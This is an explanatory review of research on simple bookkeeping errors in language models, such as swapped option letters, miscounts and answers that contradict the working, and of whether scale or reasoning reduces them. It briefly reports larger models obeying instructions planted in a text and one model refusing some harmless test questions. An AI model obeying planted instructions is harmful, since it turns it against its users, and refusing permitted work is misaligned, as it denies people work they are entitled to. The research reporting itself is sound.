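# Which simple bookkeeping errors persist in language models despite scale

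## What a bookkeeping error is and how to tell whether it shrinks

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. People use them to answer questions, write software and fill in forms, and the best now do work that very few humans can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a machine-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis with failures at tasks most people find routine. Many of those failures are bookkeeping errors, which are slips in keeping track of labels, positions, counts, negations or results on a task that needs no expert knowledge.

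This report covers six kinds of bookkeeping error, including swapped option letters, ignored negation and wrong counts. A model swaps option letters if, for example, it writes that the capital of Australia is Canberra, which is option C, but then gives its answer as B, which is Sydney. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) includes an example of an ignored "not". When asked whether a beagle is not a type of dog or not a type of pigeon, the larger models of the time leaned towards dog, although the correct answer is pigeon. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), the small open model Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 every time it was asked to count ten repeated items.

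The fourth kind is pointing to the neighbouring line. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *The Position Curse*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a piece of code with two branches and asked for the second-to-last one, which is the first. The model usually got it wrong. Another kind is a final answer that contradicts the working. Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, had Claude Sonnet 4 evaluate chains of seven true-or-false operations. In one run it made 34 errors, and in all 34 the written steps correctly reached "True" but the model then answered "False".

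The last kind of error is a wrong value in a valid record, such as an invoice total entered as 1,280.00 when the invoice has 1,820.00. The number is well formed, so software that checks only the form will accept it. According to *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), nearly all models can produce valid JSON, a common text format for records, but the best got only 83.0% of the values right when the source was text.

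### What the errors have in common

None of these tasks requires a fact that the model lacks, and sometimes the right answer is demonstrably available to it. Rao and colleagues took 31 of Claude's faulty chains from another run, pasted each into a fresh conversation and asked what value the last step had produced. Claude gave the correct value all 31 times. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) reports that when a model miscounted a list, a simple formula fitted to its internal activity still recovered the true count 85% to 96% of the time, against about 7% for a control.

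So teaching a model more facts need not cure such errors, though the model may still lack something else. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models to count strings of identical items and found that exact counting breaks down abruptly, at a median length of 50. They also looked inside six open models and could not find the exact count anywhere past that length. Those models presumably have all the arithmetic they need, but they lack a way to keep a long tally, and a larger or differently trained model might well have a better one. Whether bookkeeping errors shrink as models improve therefore has to be tested separately for each kind of error.

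The definition is imprecise because a task can be simple at every step and still be long enough to tire anyone. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses tests that grow longer without requiring any new idea, and calls the longer versions "tedious" rather than difficult. Slips on such tasks count as bookkeeping errors too.

### How a model produces an answer

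A model reads and writes in tokens, which are short chunks of text such as a common word, part of a rarer one, a few digits, or a punctuation mark. To write, it passes all the text so far through a fixed series of computations and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one token, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

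Because this loop involves randomness, a model can answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly the next. The loop also has no rule that forces a new token to agree with the earlier ones. In the Canberra example, the model picks the letter B from a list of probabilities, as it does every other token. Training makes the matching letter very likely but not certain.

Reasoning effort is the amount of intermediate text, or chain of thought, a model may write before it answers. This text helps because each token gets only one pass through the model's layers. A model that writes out its steps can read earlier results back in, instead of having to do the whole job in the single pass it gets when it must answer at once.

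Rao and colleagues observed the difference in GPT-4o. They invented a name, TARN, for the operation that gives "True" only when both inputs are false. On two-step TARN problems, the model replied in about five tokens and got 36% right. On three-step problems, it wrote out its work in about 321 tokens a reply, which raised its accuracy to 98% even though the problems were longer.

Dai and Fan point out that written steps carry a running value well only if the model can tie it to some landmark in the text. A note such as "After the March payment the balance is 40" works, but "Seventeen so far", written partway through a row of identical marks, doesn't show which mark was the seventeenth.

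### Three senses of "bigger and better"

When someone claims that better models will fix an error, the claim can mean three things.

Strictly speaking, scale means size within one model family, where the recipe stays the same but the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), training data and computation increase. Zhang and colleagues tested three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model on lists of 20 letters. From the smallest to the largest, accuracy at finding a letter by its position rose from 22.9% to 83.9% when counting from the start, but only from 5.8% to 16.1% when counting from the end.

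It can also mean a newer generation, in which the developer may change size, data and training methods all at once. Dai and Fan found that the median length up to which models count reliably rose 1.6-fold across release years, while the amount of text the models could take in grew about 80-fold. The improvement in counting was slow, and the comparison can't isolate which change was responsible. Comparisons across families have the same weakness. McKenzie and colleagues warn that families mix size and data in different proportions, so lining them up by computing power can mislead. They had no computing figure for GPT-4 and were unsure whether to treat it as part of the same series as its predecessors.

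Or it can mean more reasoning by the same model. Here the results go in every direction:

- Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off. The median change in how far they could count was zero, although the median pair used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on.
- On the letter lists, reasoning took one larger Qwen model from 63% to 94%, Zhang and colleagues report, and did little or nothing for the two smallest.
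- Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, asked how many fruits an apple and an orange make, with irrelevant mathematics inserted before the question. Claude Opus 4 scored almost 100% with little or no reasoning and 85% to 90% when it reasoned at length.

"Scale doesn't fix this" is thus an incomplete sentence until it specifies which of the three has failed to help.

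### One attempt and many attempts

The usual headline score is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct. For bookkeeping, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all of k attempts at the same task succeed, is often more informative. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced this measure. It is easy to confuse with the older pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, but pass^k falls as k grows, while pass@k rises.

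To estimate pass^k, run each task n times, count the c successes, and ask what share of the possible groups of k attempts contains no failure:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over tasks,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Say a model gets a question right in five of six attempts. Its pass@1 on that question is 83%. There are 15 ways to choose four attempts from the six, and only five of them avoid the failure, so its pass^4 is 33%.

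Small error rates compound over repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 98% chance of being right and the attempts are independent, the chance that 16 in a row are right is 0.98^16, or about 72%. To raise that to 99%, each attempt would have to be right about 99.94% of the time.

That sum assumes that failures are independent. Suppose two models both average 98%. One has a 2% chance of failing any question, so its pass^16 is 72%. The other always fails the same 2% of questions and passes the rest, so its pass^16 is 98%. A model that averages 98% can have a pass^16 anywhere between these two, which is why average score and pass^16 can rank models differently. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, with 20 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on pass@1, with 58.31%, but second on pass^20, with 46.89%. If its failures had been spread evenly over the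 tasks, its pass^20 would have been about 0.002%, so it evidently failed mostly on the same tasks each time.

That difference matters in practice because users can learn not to give a model tasks it always fails, but they can't avoid slips that may occur in any task. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) makes a related distinction between failure at a task and performance that looks adequate but is unstable. Testing each question only once is not enough to tell the two apart.

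### The shapes a trend can take

The simplest trend is a steady decline in errors as models grow. Errors can also stay flat, as with reasoning and counting identical items. A few years ago, researchers were surprised to find that errors could also rise with size.

McKenzie and colleagues ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest launched in 2022 to find such cases. They received 99 submissions and awarded third prizes to 11 tasks on which larger models did worse. They withheld the higher prizes, mainly because the evidence that the failures would matter in the real world was not convincing enough.

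In one winning task, models must round numbers such as 93786.33378597 to two significant digits, choosing between the correct answer, 94000, and 93786.33, which is rounded to two decimal places. Small models guessed and scored about 50%. Many larger models scored well below that because they had learned to round competently but rounded to decimal places instead of significant digits. The organisers use the term "distractor task" for an easier task that a model does instead of the one it was given. A score below chance shows that the model is systematically doing the wrong thing rather than guessing.

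If that is the mechanism, an even larger model might learn to do the task it was given, and accuracy would rise again. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tried the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM, whose largest version used about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. With scale, accuracy fell and then rose on six tasks, kept falling on four, and rose throughout on one. They call the distractor account speculative, and they stress that a U shape doesn't mean a task is solved, because the largest model often did no better than the smallest. Results had improved further by 2025, when Gema and colleagues ran nine of the tasks on Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini. Accuracy mostly stayed flat or rose with more reasoning, and it was near-perfect on several tasks.

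The trend can also reverse. On a contest task about ignoring instructions planted in a text, models improved up to a point and then got worse, apparently because they had become good enough at following instructions to follow the planted ones. Extrapolating from small or old models therefore risks either overestimating or underestimating larger or newer ones, and a failure from 2023 is weak evidence about a model from late 2026.

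### Two traps in reading results

Researchers who study easy mistakes tend to collect questions that models get wrong, which is a sensible way to find errors but a poor way to estimate how common they are. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models missed it at least once in four tries, or 20 tries in total. A question that each model misses 5% of the time has a 64% chance of being kept, while one that each misses 0.1% of the time has a 2% chance. The finished test is therefore heavily weighted toward questions that models often miss, and Kelly and colleagues say that it does not represent everyday queries.

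Choosing questions that models missed can also distort trends. Some of the original misses were bad luck, so the same models would probably do a little better on a second run. A later model's gain over those first results may be partly due to the same effect. Comparisons among models that weren't used to choose the questions are safer, and 16 of the 18 models in that test came out after the questions had been collected.

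Test conditions can also make a model look less capable than it is. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 misidentified the second-to-last letter of "X, V, Z, Y" 27% of the time, but they told it to reply with only a single letter and switched reasoning off in the runs through the programming interface. In other tests, models can't use tools, so a model that could count a list exactly with one line of code has to count it unaided. When Rao and colleagues capped answers at 256 tokens, measured accuracy on some problems fell by 30 to 54 percentage points because the cap cut the working short.

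Such tests are still worth running because they isolate what the model can do on its own, but they don't measure how often it will go wrong in use. The figures are probably too pessimistic for a chat assistant that reasons at length and can run code, though they may be about right for a system that fills in thousands of records with reasoning turned off to save money.

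## A test of whether models get easy questions right every time

Most of the studies above test for one kind of error. For Humanity's First Exam, researchers at Google asked 18 recent models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 544 easy questions of many kinds, six times each, and measured how often a model answered a question correctly all six times. *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) announced the test on 24 November 2026.

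### How the researchers built the test

Kelly and colleagues started from social-media posts that showed new models making elementary mistakes. They grouped the mistakes under 23 skills, such as reversing a string, obeying a formatting rule, tracking an object through a series of moves and reading a simple chart. Then they wrote new questions for each skill. Each question had to be easy to explain and need no expertise, and a wrong answer from a leading model had to look absurd. In one question, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them.

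Each starting question has a family of variants with the same logic but different names, wording or images. In one family, the starting question asks for the colour of the second letter of every word in a picture. Its variants ask for the colours of the third letters on a neon sign, of the vowels in a phrase, and of the second consonants on a whiteboard.

The researchers required a miss on every starting question and kept a variant only if at least one of seven models from mid-2026 got it wrong at least once. They then dropped 64 families because the starting question was too hard for people. An audit removed 115 of the remaining 251 for faults such as ambiguous images, wrong reference answers and variants that changed the task. That left 136 families of four prompts each, of which 57 are text only and 79 include images.

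Four people tried each starting question with pen and paper, without calculators, search or copy-and-paste. A question was kept only if at least three of the four got it right. On the 136 questions kept, 90.8% of their answers were right, and a typical answer took about a minute. Because of how the questions were selected, that figure slightly overstates people's accuracy, which was 80.3% before this filter.

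An easy question in this test is one that a careful person can answer in a minute, but people still make mistakes. When asked to list the capital letters in a sentence, three of four people left one out or added one. If mistakes were independent, someone with the average score of 90.8% who answered each of the four prompts in a family once would get all four right only about 68% of the time. The researchers never gave people the variants or asked them to repeat a question, so there is no human consistency score to compare with the models' scores.

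The models had no tools and no special instructions. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared each final answer with the reference answer. Claude Fable 5.2 then checked the answers marked wrong and flagged only 3% of them as possibly correct.

### Sixteen right answers out of sixteen

The main measure is family pass^4, the chance that four attempts at each of a family's four prompts are all correct. It is the product of the four separate pass^4 scores:

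family pass^4 = pass^4(prompt 1) × pass^4(prompt 2) × pass^4(prompt 3) × pass^4(prompt 4), averaged over families.

This measure is harsh. If a model makes one mistake in its 24 attempts at a family, three prompts have a pass^4 of 100% and the fourth has 33%. The family then scores 33%, although the model was right 96% of the time. Three mistakes on the same prompt reduce the family's score to zero.

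The five models that did best on this measure were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts but scored only 80.5% to 92.4% on family pass^4. The table gives results for nine of the 18 models, each at the highest reasoning effort the researchers tried. The last four columns break down family pass^4 by type of task.

| Model | Single attempt | Family pass^4 | Maths and algorithmic | Reasoning and language | Spatial and positional | Vision |
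|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 88.9% | 90.1% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 83.7% | 85.6% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 83.3% | 86.4% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 88.9% | 84.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 83.7% | 73.1% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 74.3% | 62.4% |
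| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 55.8% | 51.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 70.8% | 81.5% | 33.4% | 30.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 30.0% | 52.2% | 9.2% | 21.3% |

Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single attempts and by 29.4 points on family pass^4, where small error rates compound because all 16 attempts must be correct. If each model's mistakes were spread evenly over all its attempts, Astra would score about 70% on family pass^4 and Opus about 23%. Both score far higher because their mistakes cluster on particular prompts.

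### Newer generations and larger models

OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*) and its successor in November. Single-attempt accuracy rose by only one percentage point between them, from 96.8% to 97.8%, but the share of families without a perfect 16 fell by more than half, from 16.6% to 7.6%. About two-thirds of that gain came from the vision questions. With only 136 families, the two models' margins of error are several points wide and overlap slightly.

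Anthropic's gain was larger and started from a lower level, with family pass^4 rising from 49.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 73.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. The score on spatial and positional tasks more than doubled, and the score on maths and algorithmic tasks, which include most of the text-based bookkeeping, rose from 70.8% to 83.3%.

The researchers also ran 11 older models, but several of them had helped to select the questions, which lowers their scores. Of the others, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 54.2% on family pass^4, compared with 86.9% for GPT-6.2 Sol, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 32.9%, compared with 67.6% for Sonnet 5.5. Newer generations made slips much less often on this test.

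The smallest models are an exception. GPT-6 Luna scored 25.6%, slightly below the 28.6% of GPT-5.6 Luna, although the older model wrote nearly three times as much reasoning. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 18.6%, about the same as the 18.3% of its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, even though the predecessor was on the selection panel. A company that uses a small model can't assume that the next version will make fewer slips.

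Larger models usually do better than smaller ones of the same generation. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the efficient one for everyday work. Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Sol. At Google, however, the mid-range Gemini 4 Neon beat the flagship Gemini 4 Carbon by 5.3 points, and at Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.6 points below the smaller Sonnet 5.5. Kelly and colleagues attribute Opus's lower score largely to refusals, because its safety filters blocked 1.6% of its attempts at these harmless questions. But if every refusal and every answer cut off for length counted as correct, Opus would still be 2.6 points behind.

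None of these gaps is large compared with the margins of error. Tier is only a rough guide to scale, because models sold under different names may differ in training as well as size.

### Where the errors are

The models did worst on vision, where people did best. On the starting questions, the 18 models averaged 98% on maths and algorithmic tasks and 83% on vision. On the larger set of candidate questions, people scored 76% on maths and algorithmic tasks and 84% on vision. Because the question sets differ, only the order of the categories is comparable.

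Models still do worse with images than with text alone when they have to be consistent. The nine best models scored 83% to 97% on text-only families and 64% to 89% on families with images. The gap is smaller for the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored eight points lower with images than without.

To find the causes of the errors, the researchers took the 1,492 cases in which a model gave at least one wrong answer to a prompt. Claude Fable 5.2 read one wrong answer from each case and assigned it a cause. When each case was weighted by its number of wrong answers, errors of visual perception made up 73% of the total. The two largest groups were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%).

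In 40% of the cases, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, and that was true of 173 of the 303 counting errors. Such answers look plausible and seldom come with a warning. Claude models expressed doubt or offered an alternative in 39% of their failed cases, Google's models in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Nobody checked how often the models hedge when they are right, so it is unclear how useful a hedge is as a warning.

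In another 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or missed a change to a well-known question, for example by giving the standard answer to a riddle whose key condition the researchers had altered.

Pure bookkeeping errors on text were a small part of the total. Fable found 132 cases in which a model made a mistake in a simple text procedure. The five smallest models made 111 of these mistakes, about 22 each, while the other 13 models made 21, fewer than two each. In 42 of the 132 cases, the model worked out the right result step by step and then wrote a different answer. A later section covers this answer mismatch.

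These labels are approximate. The researchers only spot-checked them, and Fable was itself one of the models under test. When Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the labeling, it assigned the same cause in 84% of cases and put visual perception at 72%, but it found near misses in 32% of cases rather than 40%. A second judge also can't resolve the ambiguity in the category of miscounted objects. If a model reports five keys on a ring that holds six, it may have missed a partly hidden key, or it may have seen all six and lost count. Only the second is a bookkeeping error, but both produce the same wrong answer.

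### What more reasoning changed

More reasoning helped a lot with text but very little with images. Going from low to the highest effort raised family pass^4, averaged across the 18 models, by 28.5 points on following strict instructions and 26.0 on reordering or editing strings, but by only 1.9 on counting objects in images. Gemini 4 Carbon's score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on maths and algorithmic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. A model can use written steps to keep track of letters it has already read, but they help less if it misread the image to begin with.

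A little reasoning can produce most of the improvement. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% with no reasoning, 36.6% at low effort, and 44.7% at high effort, so low effort achieved 78% of the gain seen at high effort.

Models differed widely in how much they gained from the highest setting. Gemini 4 Neon scored about the same at both levels. Gemini 4 Hydrogen's total also barely changed, but its score on maths and algorithmic tasks rose from 85.5% to 93.3%, while its vision score fell from 62.1% to 47.9%. The vision score covers only 51 families, so the fall could be partly chance, but there is no sign that longer reasoning helped Hydrogen on vision tasks.

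OpenAI's two Astra models show why model generation and reasoning effort should be considered separately. At the highest effort, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra does better than GPT-6 Astra, but at low effort it does worse, with a family pass^4 of 74.3% against 80.9%. On maths and algorithmic tasks, it scored 57.2% against 91.7%. The likely reason is that GPT-6.2 Astra reasons less at the low setting, writing an average of 14 reasoning tokens per answer against GPT-6 Astra's 65. A business that switched to the newer model and left the setting on low might therefore see more slips in text.

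### Constant, occasional and shared failures

On average across the models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 comes from prompts that a model missed every time and half from prompts that it missed only sometimes. The split varies a lot between models, as the single-prompt scores show. GPT-6 Luna gets 85.4% of prompts right at least once in four attempts but only 60.9% right all four times, so it misses many prompts only some of the time. For GPT-6.2 Astra the two figures are 97.9% and 97.5%, so nearly all of its remaining errors are on prompts it misses every time.

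Reasoning effort had a lot to do with that. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra also got 97.9% of prompts right at least once in four attempts, but only 90.7% right all four times. Extra reasoning thus removed most of its occasional slips but didn't reduce the share of prompts it failed every time, which stayed at about 2%. Taking the most common answer from several runs would have helped at low effort but would do very little at the highest effort.

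Kelly and colleagues conclude that when leading models fail easy tasks, the cause is rarely a lack of ability, since the top 12 solve at least 99.3% of families at least once. This is weak evidence, because a family counts as solved after one success in 16 attempts. A model that always solved one prompt in each family and never solved the other three would still score 100%.

Better evidence comes from how failures are distributed within a family. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one prompt, and the model solved the other three on all six attempts. A model that could not do the task at all would tend to fail all four prompts, so the failures seem to come from something about the particular prompt, such as an awkward overlap in its image.

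Different companies' models also tend to fail on the same prompt. In families where at least three models failed, the worst prompt accounted for 61% of the failures on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had fallen on a random prompt. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt. It produced 78 failures in 108 attempts, while the other three prompts together produced 11. Agreement between two companies' models is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is right than it would be if their errors were unrelated.

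Some of these shared failures may instead be due to wrong reference answers or unclear prompts. The researchers audited every family, and the spatial one passed. But they threw out almost half of the families they examined, so a few faulty prompts may well have got through, and nobody tested the variants on people. The scores for reasoning and language look slightly suspicious for this reason. Among the effort levels with a published breakdown, the highest score any model reached there is 88.9%, which is what a model gets if it answers 16 of the 18 families perfectly and fails the other two. Six combinations of model and effort level scored exactly that. Two families may contain a trap that catches every model, or their reference answers may be open to dispute. A handful of faulty prompts would hardly affect GPT-6 Luna's score, but they could account for a good part of GPT-6.2 Astra's remaining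 errors.

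## Choosing the right option and writing the wrong letter

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to decide which option is right and then write the letter for that option. Researchers use the term "symbol binding" for the link between an option's content and its letter. In the Canberra example, the model chooses the right option but writes the wrong letter.

A wrong letter doesn't show whether a model chose the wrong option or chose the right one and wrote the wrong letter for it. A model asked for the capital of Australia may simply not know the answer. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) therefore built a test in which choosing the right option is trivial. The prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four colours. Every model they tested could write the word "yellow", so any wrong letter had to come from the multiple-choice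 format. Many of the models also got the letter right every time or nearly so, yet did far worse on harder questions, so their mistakes on those questions came mostly from not knowing the answer.

### A score for agreement across orderings

Another way to test binding is to reorder the options. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) gave GPT-3 the options (A) pizza, (B) lollipop and (C) French beans, and it chose A. When they reversed the order, it still chose A, which now stood for French beans.

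To compare models, they ask each question under every possible ordering of the options and record the content of the option the model picks. The score is the share of orderings in which the model makes its most common pick. Four options have 24 possible orderings. If a model picks Canberra in 18 of them and Sydney in the other six, it scores 18/24, or 0.75. A model that always writes A picks each city in six orderings and scores 0.25, the lowest possible score with four options.

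This score doesn't depend on correctness. A model that picks Sydney in all 24 orderings scores a perfect 1.0 even though it is wrong every time. Robinson and colleagues intended this, so that they could measure binding separately from knowledge. But the separation is incomplete, because a model that assigns similar probabilities to two cities may switch between them when the order changes, even if it never confuses their letters. A low score is therefore better evidence of weak binding on easy questions than on hard ones.

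On 100 science questions, GPT-2 and the smaller of two InstructGPT models scored close to 0.25. The larger InstructGPT and Codex, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further, scored about twice as high as GPT-3. Size seemed to help but wasn't enough, since Jurassic-1 Jumbo, with 178 billion parameters, scored below the slightly smaller GPT-3.

Weak binding also hid some of what GPT-3 could do. When it answered by letter, it got 41.4% of the science questions right. When Robinson and colleagues instead compared the probabilities it assigned to the text of each option, it got up to 57.4%. Codex did better when answering by letter, with 83.0% against 65.6%.

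### Faults that look alike

Reordering the options can change a model's answer for several reasons. The model may have weak binding, so that it loses track of which letter belongs to which content. It may have a letter preference, giving a token such as "A" extra probability whatever A stands for. Or it may have a position preference, favouring, say, the last option in the list whatever its label. Because A always comes first in an ordinary list, reordering the options can't separate a letter preference from a position preference. A researcher has to change the labels and keep the order to tell them apart.

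*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested this with 400 questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. The models saw only the answer options, not the questions, which made their habits easy to see because they had little else to go on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first option 9.2% of the time when the labels were Latin letters, 9.8% when they were Cyrillic letters and 9.0% when they were digits, so its avoidance of the first option clearly had little to do with the letter A. The labels did affect how often it picked the last option, which ranged from 31.0% with digits to 47.7% with Cyrillic letters.

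Other researchers have found that letters are the main cause. *GYROval* (2026) describes the direction of the bias as disputed but its size as well established, and cites an experiment in which GPT-4 chose the same slot up to 91.67% of the time. Different models have different biases, so both sides may be right about the models they tested.

A preference for certain letters or places doesn't fully explain why the order of the options affects a model's answer. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) gave two small models questions with 20 options each. Shuffling all the options changed 17.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 11.0% of Gemma 4 12B's. A second test shuffled only the options that the model had practically ruled out. This still changed 15.3% of Qwen's answers and 6.0% of Gemma's, even though the plausible options kept their letters and places.

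### Where a model picks the option and where it finds the letter

Wiegreffe and colleagues also looked inside models to see when the two jobs happen. They used activation patching, which means copying part of a model's internal state from one run into another to see whether the output changes. They ran the same question twice, with the correct option at A in one run and at B in the other. Then they copied the state at the last token, one layer at a time, from the B run into the A run. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, copying layer 24 was enough to change the answer from A to B on the colour task.

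In the layer responsible, the effect came mainly from the attention mechanisms, which bring in information from earlier in the text. Later layers then raised the probability of the chosen letter. When the labels were unusual, such as Q, Z, R and X, some models first gave high values to A, B, C and D and switched to the prompt's labels only in late layers.

Because Wiegreffe and colleagues patched only the last token, they couldn't tell whether the model had settled on an option before it got there. In January 2026, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked earlier in the text. They studied Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B with 2,365 school science questions, in four steps:

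1. They trained a probe, which is a simple classifier that tries to read one fact from a model's internal state. Placed at the line break after each option, it had to predict whether the model would choose that option. It did this well from the middle layers onward. On a colour-copying task, without retraining, it picked out the right option every time in the middle-to-late layers.
2. They trained another probe to predict which of the four options would win. It succeeded at the line break after the last option, before the model had read the word "Answer". At the tokens of the answer line itself, it succeeded only in late layers.
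3. They shuffled the letters but left the option texts in place, so that the first option might now have the label C. In the training questions the first option was always A, so a probe that predicted "A" could have been reading either the place or the letter. After the shuffle, the probe at the end of the list still found the place of the winning option but could no longer predict its letter. Near the answer the results were reversed: the probe found the letter and lost the place.
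4. They patched the signals that the second probe had been reading. Changing them at the end of the list had almost no effect on the letter the model wrote. Changing them at the opening bracket just before the answer had a strong effect.

The third step is the best evidence for two stages because it shows the winning content first and its letter later. The fourth shows that the early signal doesn't set the letter directly. A model can therefore represent the right option internally and still need further computation to produce the right letter.

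One result fits this account less well. The line breaks between options carry a signal that marks an option as correct, and Wong and colleagues also moved this signal from one run to another. The signal affected the final letter far more when they moved it to the option with the same letter than when they moved it to the option with the same text. Some information tied to the label therefore seems to be present early on.

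Wong and colleagues found a place where binding could fail, but they didn't study wrong letters directly or show that real errors happen there. Both models were small and answered immediately, and a model that reasons in writing first may work differently.

### Reordering from Llama 2 to GPT-6

Early models were very sensitive to the order of the options. *GYROval* cites work from 2024 in which reordering them lowered performance by 13% to 75%. In *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained two Llama 2 models on a broad knowledge test and then moved every correct answer to the same letter. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 54.6% on the original test, 65.7% with all the correct answers at A, and 45.6% with all of them at B. The 13-billion-parameter model, nearly twice the size, still had a preference,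 but for B. It scored 59.2% on the original test, 54.8% with the answers at A, and 64.6% with them at B.

Reasoning models from 2025 did much better. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight of them 1,037 questions from the Law School Admission Test, first in the original order and then with the five options shuffled. Among the six that Ku classes as frontier models, the share of questions that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right ranged from 0.5% (five questions) for GPT-5 to 6.2% (64 questions) for the open model QwQ-32B. For two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the shares were 30% and 25%.

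These counts leave out changes from one wrong answer to another and include changes that would have happened without shuffling. When Ku asked each question five times in the same order, the small models gave the same answer all five times on only 35% and 45% of the questions, compared with 93% for GPT-5. Much of the small models' instability was therefore probably random.

Ku found no systematic preference for any position. The stronger evidence is that no model's answers departed significantly from an even spread over the five letters. Ku also cites the balance of gains and losses after the shuffle, when the 7-billion-parameter model lost 150 questions and gained 158. This is weak evidence, because a random shuffle moves about as many correct answers into a favoured position as out of it, so even a biased model could gain about as many questions as it lost.

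In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Ok, Park and Lee (2026) tested three OpenAI models from the second half of 2026 on 535 knowledge questions, requiring a one-letter reply. They compared two runs in the same order with two runs in different orders, a comparison the law-school study lacks.

| Model | Answer changed, same order | Answer changed, different order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
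| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

For Sol and Terra, reordering the options changed the answer about as often as asking the same question again. The difference was clear only for Luna, a small model, at about four percentage points. Someone who measured only the right-hand column would have attributed all 21% to the order. A cautious test found no position preference in any of the three models.

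Results were similar for longer lists. *Decision Models as Rerankers* (2026) had models choose relevant documents from lists of up to 100 search results. Shuffling the list changed Gemini Decision 1's scores by at most 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, well within the margin of error. Perplexity Flash v1.2's scores changed more, falling by 0.026 on one set of queries and rising by 0.037 on another. These scores are averages, so individual choices may have changed more than the scores did.

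At least one newly tested model still has a large position bias. *Maya a1* (2026) describes a small model built to choose among options instead of writing text token by token. The model was right 77.1% of the time when the correct option came first and 67.0% when it came last. Further training on the task cut this 10.1-point gap to 2.9 points, and training with shuffled options left a 1.6-point gap in favour of the last position.

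### Two behaviours inside one bias score

Researchers often measure option bias by counting how often a model picks each letter over a whole test and calculating how uneven the counts are. Ok and colleagues showed in October 2026 that this score mixes two behaviours. If every option appears equally often in every position, then

unevenness of all answers = flip rate × positional skew.

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the content the model chooses changes when the options are reordered. The positional skew measures how unevenly the model's answers to those questions are spread across the letters. The skew and the overall unevenness are both standard deviations of the letters' shares of the answers.

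The equation holds because a model that chooses the same option in every rotation uses each letter equally often. If the four cities rotate through the four places, a model that always picks Canberra answers A, B, C and D once each. Only questions where the chosen option changes can make the letter counts uneven. For example, when asked which type of energy a radiator gives off, Phi-3-mini answered A under all four rotations, and so chose heat, electrical, solar and light in turn.

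Two models can have the same unevenness score even when one changes its answer on twice as many questions. For example, given 100 questions with four options each, one model might change its answer on 20, choosing A for 40% of its answers to those questions and each other letter for 20%. Another might change its answer on 40 but favor A less, choosing it for 32.5% of its answers to those questions and each other letter for 22.5%. Both would choose A in 28% of all their answers and have an unevenness of 0.017.

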